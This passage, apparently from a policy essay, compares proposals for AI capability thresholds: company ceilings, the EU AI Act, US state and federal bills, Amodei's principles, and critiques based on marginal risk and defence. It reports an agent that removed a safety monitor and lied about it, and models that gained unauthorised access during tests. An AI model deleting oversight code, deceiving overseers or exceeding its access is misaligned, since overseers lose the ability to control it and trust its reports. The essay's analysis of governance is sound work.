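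The Vanguard USA mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. People found out, which is mildly reassuring, but the case shows that a monitor must also withstand interference from the model it monitors.

Monitoring is a sensible first condition because it does not require guessing which ability will appear next. But it is not enough by itself. A developer might know that a model is helping someone attack a hospital and still be too slow to stop it, and a thief who copied the parameters could run the model unmonitored.

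### No number, no date and no referee

The proposals lack the details needed for a working limit. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not say exactly what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it. The essay of 30 November does not fill these gaps or give governments a specific role. Altman acknowledged on X that the proposal was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

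A limit defined relative to human ability would be the hardest to specify. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", but the published scores compare models only with each other. A model may also be far better than any mathematician at proofs and worse than a competent assistant at organising a month of work, so someone would have to decide which abilities count. Altman and Brockman say that society must settle how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose a way to decide.

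Other developers have so far supported the measurement more than the limit. Suleyman said Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's transparency and would publish its own progress on a common test, but he did not commit the company to stop at any score. Dario Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, though he wants the law to impose the limits. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. This objection matters less when the score is used to set a ceiling than when it is used to judge a product, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

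Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many possible schemes to control the pace of development, and hoped more companies would publish theirs. Nathan Calvin asked Anthropic to do so, arguing that OpenAI's decision to publish shows the figures can't be very commercially sensitive. OpenAI disagrees, saying that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. thezvi suggests that Anthropic is silent for a legal reason, because it recently went public and is restricted in what it can say until 14 December. Anthropic also says in its share prospectus that its call to pace development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

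The main weakness of a voluntary ceiling is that no company can make its rivals observe it. OpenAI says it paused some of its work in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that the pause set it back against competitors. Shared scores would let each company see how close the others were to the limit, but would not let it make them stop.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

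Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set a limit that no company could lift. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its text (NDTV, *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026), and presented the bill in detail on 23 September.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

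According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This would work only if developers can remove them, but with hacking they may only be able to suppress the behaviour or delete the model.

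The Los Angeles Times reports that the bill's supporters include people who work on the technology. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to gambling on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office also cited cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. These cases are good evidence that companies can lose control of models they are testing, but less evidence that control will always be impossible, which a permanent ban seems to assume.

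Altman and Brockman share the fear but do not support the remedy. In their essay, they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But they expect more capable AI to speed up science, find treatments for diseases and strengthen cyber defence, and they would let the limit rise as safety improves. The sponsors object that this leaves the decision with the companies. Sanders said the country cannot let a few chief executives "write their own rules".

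The ban would also need a workable definition. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary quoted by MeriTalk is broader, covering a system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the broader wording, a prosecutor might argue that the ban already applied to GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the narrower wording, the company could reply that Astra did not exceed people in most domains, and the two sides would have to agree on which domains to count.

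A ban on development is also difficult because companies often discover what a model can do only after training it. To avoid building a superintelligence by accident, they would have to stop well short of one, at a point they could measure during training. The government would therefore need something like Pachocki's ceiling even if it rejected his plan to let developers agree on it.

President Donald Trump opposes any such restriction. He told the United Nations the day before the bill's launch that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had also ordered his administration to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that was also worried about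 competition from China. An American ban would not by itself stop a Chinese developer. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But other governments would have to accept the agreements, and export controls work only while their countries depend on American technology.

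## Thresholds written into law

No company can hold its rivals to a voluntary limit, so some people want governments to set or enforce limits. A government can make all the developers under its authority accept the same delay, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview's hacking skill showed that disclosure was no longer enough. He now wants frontier models to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and the authorities to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

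Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread voluntarily when job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of them. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that refuses to follow could still endanger the public.

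### Counting operations

Lawmakers first set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same threshold in their laws.

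A developer can estimate the count from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

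6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations

which puts it just over the European threshold. To reach the American one, the same model would need about 167 trillion tokens.

The formula covers only pretraining. The EU and California also count later stages, such as fine-tuning, so a model that is below a threshold after pretraining can cross it before release. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. A model that stores 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token therefore needs about 5.1 × 10^24 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens. That is about half the European threshold, though the model is ten times the size of the one in the first example.

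Even an exact count of training compute excludes the computing that people do after a model's release. Users can give a finished model more time to reason, which OpenAI says already produces stronger results in cybersecurity. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, giving it some of the larger model's skill with much less computing. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, in 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that a law aimed at the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security.

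Under European law, a provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The threshold therefore serves as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But the Commission can designate a dangerous small model only if it notices the model.

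### The EU leaves the risk tiers to the companies

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, test their models against deliberate misuse, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Business Standard. The Act does not state how good at hacking a model may become. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

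The safety chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider normally defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider must explain why the tiers are appropriate and how it decides, with a margin for error, whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must take further measures, which can include keeping the model off the market.

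The code describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people or by automating the discovery of flaws. One provider might set its first tier at a model that can find simple flaws in small programs, and its second at a model that can break into a defended corporate network unaided. Another might set its first tier at the model that can break into the network. Both providers could satisfy the code if they justified their choices.

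This is still an improvement on a purely voluntary framework. Because tiers must be measurable, the Commission has grounds to challenge words such as "meaningful" and "substantial", which company thresholds often leave undefined. It can also compare providers' tiers and ask why they differ. Minimum tiers in the code would make its task easier, but a fixed description of dangerous hacking might soon be out of date.

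Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

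These powers depend on a model being on the European market. The Commission has little power over a company that trains a model in California and uses it only in its American offices. Regulating the internal use that OpenAI and Anthropic now worry about most therefore requires a rule where the developers are based.

### State laws in America

The table compares two state laws and one bill. It uses the amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025.

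| Measure | Who it covers | What harm counts | Who checks | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The developer, which must disclose its use of outside evaluators | None |
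| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | Closely follows SB 53 | The developer, which reports to a new state office | None |
| California SB 813 | Developers who apply for certification | Personal injury and property damage | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | None, though a developer could fail to get a certificate |

SB 53 lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could escape the control of its developer or user. It could also carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, "with no meaningful human oversight". Because of that last condition, if a criminal chose the targets of a cyberattack and directed the model through each stage, a lawyer could argue that the harm did not count, however large it was. Company cyber thresholds cover this kind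 of help because they are based on how much the model adds to a person's abilities.

Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own capability thresholds. California can fine a company that fails to follow its framework up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. A company could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a successful model by a week, though it would also have to explain the violation to its customers.

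Companies can also write a weak framework just to comply with the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 while keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as its real internal standard. He worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much.

SB 813 would instead give developers an incentive to meet a private body's standards. A developer that met them would get a certificate, which would help it defend itself if someone sued over an injury or damage. The certifying bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. But they would want developers as customers, and a strict body might lose business to a lenient one. Much would depend on how willing the attorney general was to withdraw a body's approval.

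Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their precautions and report serious incidents.

California and New York both nearly enacted a stronger rule. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

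### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want federal rules, but they disagree about whether these should replace state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

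In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

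A legal requirement to test AI models is much weaker if the tester cannot block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require every frontier model to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. How well the framework worked would therefore depend on how well the government funded the centre. If three companies submitted models in the same month and the centre had staff for only one evaluation, two models could be released without a finished test.

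### What the government did without a new law

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. It did so without waiting for Congress, by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and contained no specific details of the security concern.

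The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the department imposed the controls because a trusted partner had reported a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards to the government. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Neither side said what technical changes had settled the matter.

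The department had already let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 before the controls ended. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a blunt tool. They divide users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone intends to attack a hospital. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred a French hospital trying to repair its software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality.

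Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). This let the department act quickly, which is useful if a model is dangerous, but it also left Anthropic and its customers with no published standard to meet. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement reproduced in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

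Later that month OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister models to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A company has even less to challenge in a request than in an order, and it is unlikely to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best products for more than two weeks.

The government has started to formalise parts of this system through Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified tests of models and the selection of trusted partners. An article from the Federation of American Scientists objects that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can judge whether an organisation deserves the status. The article proposes that federal standards and security agencies publish criteria.

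On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no penalty in court, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

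### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his outline for a federal law on 30 November. It would apply only to the companies that build the most advanced models, and it has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
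3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

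The fifth principle would turn the company frameworks' basic rule into law. Suppose an agency set a threshold at breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and required any model that reached it to be protected against theft by foreign governments. A company whose model reached the threshold with weaker protection would have to stop training or keep the model off the market until it met the requirement. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would let a qualified agency choose the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. The agency would need a clearer definition than OpenAI's "Critical", because a company that could lose a training run would have much more reason to dispute the wording.

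The 60-to-90-day wait is more concrete. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would also give researchers time to study a new model before it helped build another. Anthropic is testing a shorter wait, keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days.

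How much the wait would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is. During the wait, its researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one, the progress they lose is equivalent to

wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 90-day wait sets the company back about 21 days if the model makes research 1.3 times as fast, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect while models speed up research only modestly, and more as they approach the runaway improvement that Amodei fears. But it cannot delay the company by more than 90 days per model unless the agency extends the wait.

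Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his objection that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Under the formula, the waiting period alone would not prevent this, since several modest delays would still allow rapid growth. The pacing principle could slow progress more, but only if the agency set strict thresholds and had the independence to enforce them. thezvi similarly objects that the major developers already test their models before release, so a legal duty to do so adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

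### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives its critics another reason for doubt. In October the company circulated a draft bill to members of Congress that would let the government intervene in far fewer cases than Amodei proposes in his essay. The draft's terms below come from Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

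| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| When can the government act? | When a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | When a model poses an unacceptable risk, or passes a capability threshold without matching safety |
| Which dangers count? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security |
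| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under a defined procedure |
| Who tests? | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Government agencies or licensed outside testers |
| What about state laws? | Overrides some rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The draft takes its damage figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters that a developer must plan for. The draft instead uses them to set the threshold at which the government may step in. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below that threshold.

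The word "imminent" may be an even greater obstacle. A model that can write exploits for hospital software makes a disaster possible, but hardly imminent until someone plans an attack. By then the government might have only days to persuade a judge. A capability threshold would let it act earlier, based on test results. But a court hearing would protect a company from an official with a grudge, and the June order shows what can happen without one.

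Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI initially called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. He was much harsher after the November essay. He agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did not contain them. As an easy test, he suggested that someone write the law Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities.

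### The danger that companies capture the regulator

Other critics worry that the leading companies would shape strict rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could switch it off. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted similar accusations when Amodei made his June proposals.

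Limiting the law to the largest developers partly addresses this problem. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. A small company would face no new duties until it was close to becoming a serious rival. It would then have to pay for the tests while trying to catch up, but by that stage it could probably afford them.

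The regulator's dependence on the companies is harder to fix. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the developers or hope to. The October draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator could still expect to lose future work after a harsh report. A public fund, paid for by a levy on developers, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

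Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument would also apply to company frameworks, which rely on the same tests. It could be worse if a government wrongly approves a dangerous model, since the public may trust official approval more than a company's own. Critics who find every such approval unreliable tend to prefer an outright pause or the proposed ban on superintelligence.

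### Rules beyond one country

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and he would pair the new rules with tighter export controls on advanced chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less advanced models to learn from or steal. That would preserve some of the US lead, but it would not slow progress from methods that Chinese researchers discovered themselves.

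China's 2023 rules on generative AI would be a poor basis for a shared threshold. They require a security assessment for public-facing services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how well the underlying model can hack computers or design a pathogen.

Britain plans to seek an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. The members include the United States, China and the EU, so the agreement could cover nearly all the leading developers. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the G20 cannot fine companies or inspect their computers. Each government would still need its own power to stop a model that crossed an agreed threshold.

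## The case against drawing the line at the model

Company frameworks, Pachocki's ceiling and Amodei's proposed law all begin by measuring what a model can do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think this is the wrong place to start. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which can have enormous effects without needing to be treated like a separate species. They and other critics would rather regulate how people use AI or put the effort into defending against attacks.

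### Harm depends on use

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. An email telling staff to open the attached invoice is office work if the invoice is real and phishing if the attachment is malicious. Testing the model's ability can't distinguish the two cases, but the company that receives the email can scan the attachment, and the police can pursue the sender.

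*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month later arguably did all three. California's SB 1047 would have done the first two, though the legislature debated it. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that the paper cites SB 1047 as an example of what it opposes, and that its argument does not extend to laws on AI's present harms.

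Opponents of model-level limits cite earlier attempts to restrict information and technology that criminals could use. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by providing instructions. The government also tried to restrict encryption because criminals could use it, but later dropped most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

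Supporters of thresholds can answer that punishment comes after the harm and works only on people the authorities can reach. It does little about a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members, and it can't undo an epidemic. It also doesn't fit the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, because there was no criminal user to punish. Rules on deployment also depend on knowing what a model can do. An engineer deciding how tightly to isolate an agent needs to know what it could break out of.

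The argument is therefore a good reason not to withhold a model from everyone just because a few people might abuse it, but it gives little reason to stop testing models or imposing duties based on the results.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

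The harm a model adds is different from uplift, which measures how much the model improves an attacker's ability. A model can make an attacker far more skilled and still add little harm if the attacker already had an easier way to attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning to hacking. Defenders and attackers have long had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what makes it fail. These tools search for flaws on a scale no person can match. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether language models add enough to justify extraordinary measures if society absorbed that earlier change.

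An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. The figures are for one year of attacks on a country's hospitals.

| What is available | Damage |
|---|---|
| Existing scanning tools | $100 million |
| Those tools and a free open-weight model | $140 million |
| Also a new model, if only attackers used it | $150 million |
| Also the new model, on sale to everyone | $135 million |
| Also the new model, for vetted defenders only | $128 million |

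Attackers using the new model would do $50 million more damage than with the scanning tools, and $10 million more than with the open-weight model. If the new model is on general sale and hospitals use it to prevent $15 million of damage, its marginal risk over the open-weight model is negative, and a ban would leave hospitals $5 million worse off. Vetted access is better than general sale in this example, because it reaches enough defenders to prevent $12 million of damage without giving attackers access. A low marginal risk is therefore a strong argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a restriction that still gives defenders access.

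Comparing each model with the latest rival also invites the "risk creep" of a moving baseline, in which small increases add up.

A further objection is that fuzzers may be the wrong precedent, because they find flaws but someone still has to choose victims and carry out the attacks. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls that the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had collected more than 100,000 working logins but had time to use only one set besides Uber's before their arrest. If attackers' time was the scarce resource, software that does the attackers' work could change far more than another tool for finding flaws.

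A campaign in August 2026 suggests that it can. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z, describes how one operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print server that many schools and offices use. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

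This case makes the comparison with fuzzers look too reassuring, but the operator used a cheap open-weight model, so withholding a more advanced one from the public would not have prevented the attack. The count also measures break-ins, and breaking into a school's print server may earn a criminal nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan later argued that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods and struggle mainly to make money from their attacks. By some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks have declined in recent months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (December 2026).

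Marginal risk is still the right quantity to estimate. The claim that it is small is now weaker for cyberattacks, at least when agents carry out the entire attack, but nobody has yet measured it well enough to settle the question.

### Putting the effort into defence

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities out of most people's hands indefinitely.

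Toner distinguishes limits on the most advanced models from limits on a fixed ability. Training the most advanced model costs more every year, so a regulator can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once a model has a given ability, reproducing that ability quickly gets cheaper. She imagines a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. A threshold for hacking a power grid describes a fixed ability, so a regulator enforcing it would have to watch more people each year and would catch a smaller share of them.

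Toner would treat the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare. For cyberattacks, this might mean helping infrastructure operators rework their security and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for materials, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. In *Knight*, Kapoor and Narayanan also propose tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the controls.

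These measures work even against someone who runs a model on their own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can enforce safeguards in that case.

An early test of this approach came in October 2026, when researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. According to thezvi's *The Hackening*, several groups found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had withheld that model from everyone, these groups would have needed another way to find the flaw. But Amazon saw attackers exploiting the flaw four days before its disclosure, and news of it leaked more than six hours before the patch's planned release.

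Hurried patching also caused many of November's outages at airlines, banks and government agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which considers them a small harm to accept in order to prevent worse attacks. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* mostly agrees but attributes some of the outages to routine faults. It concludes that defenders need more advanced tools than attackers have and warns against heavy regulation. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*, by contrast, argues from the same events that models find and exploit flaws faster than the world can fix them, so developers should freeze work on more advanced ones.

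Supporters of thresholds reply that defence takes time, which restrictions can provide. Toner largely agrees. She favours delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, and wants companies to test for them so that everyone knows when to start preparing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what models can do. Defence is probably the best use of additional money, especially for schools and hospitals that can't pay for it themselves. But it does not replace thresholds, which can provide both the warning and some of the time needed to prepare.

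Toner also doubts that people could adapt if several new threats arrived within a few years. And she doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

### Who gains from a threshold

Thresholds can also favor leading companies over smaller competitors. If testing and security cost $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 50% for one that earns $100 million. A leading company that writes the rules can also choose a standard that its own safeguards already meet.

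Open-weight developers can't provide classifiers, monitoring or identity checks at any price, because they work only when the model runs on the seller's computers. A rule that requires these safeguards above some level of ability therefore amounts to a ban on open models at that level. Companies that sell access would then lose their free competitors. Outside safety researchers could not study the internal workings of such models, or retrain them to test a monitor, unless a company gave them access.

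Vetted access can have a similar effect. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Project Glasswing's early partners as vendors of critical infrastructure. These partners could fix their products while smaller competitors had to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that enforcement would keep expanding, from open models to paid access and then to research. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

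Part of this objection has a good answer. A public body can set the threshold, and a law can exempt small developers, as California's largely does. Open models also spread power to attackers, as the August campaign showed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies' thresholds weaken the stricter safety thresholds that already protect defence and infrastructure. Its argument supports keeping thresholds but no longer letting the companies set them.

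The objection is therefore strong against limits that the leading companies agree among themselves, as Altman and Brockman propose, but much weaker against public rules with a size exemption. Both would still harm open models, and better drafting won't prevent that, so supporters of thresholds have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm.

### Failures of isolation

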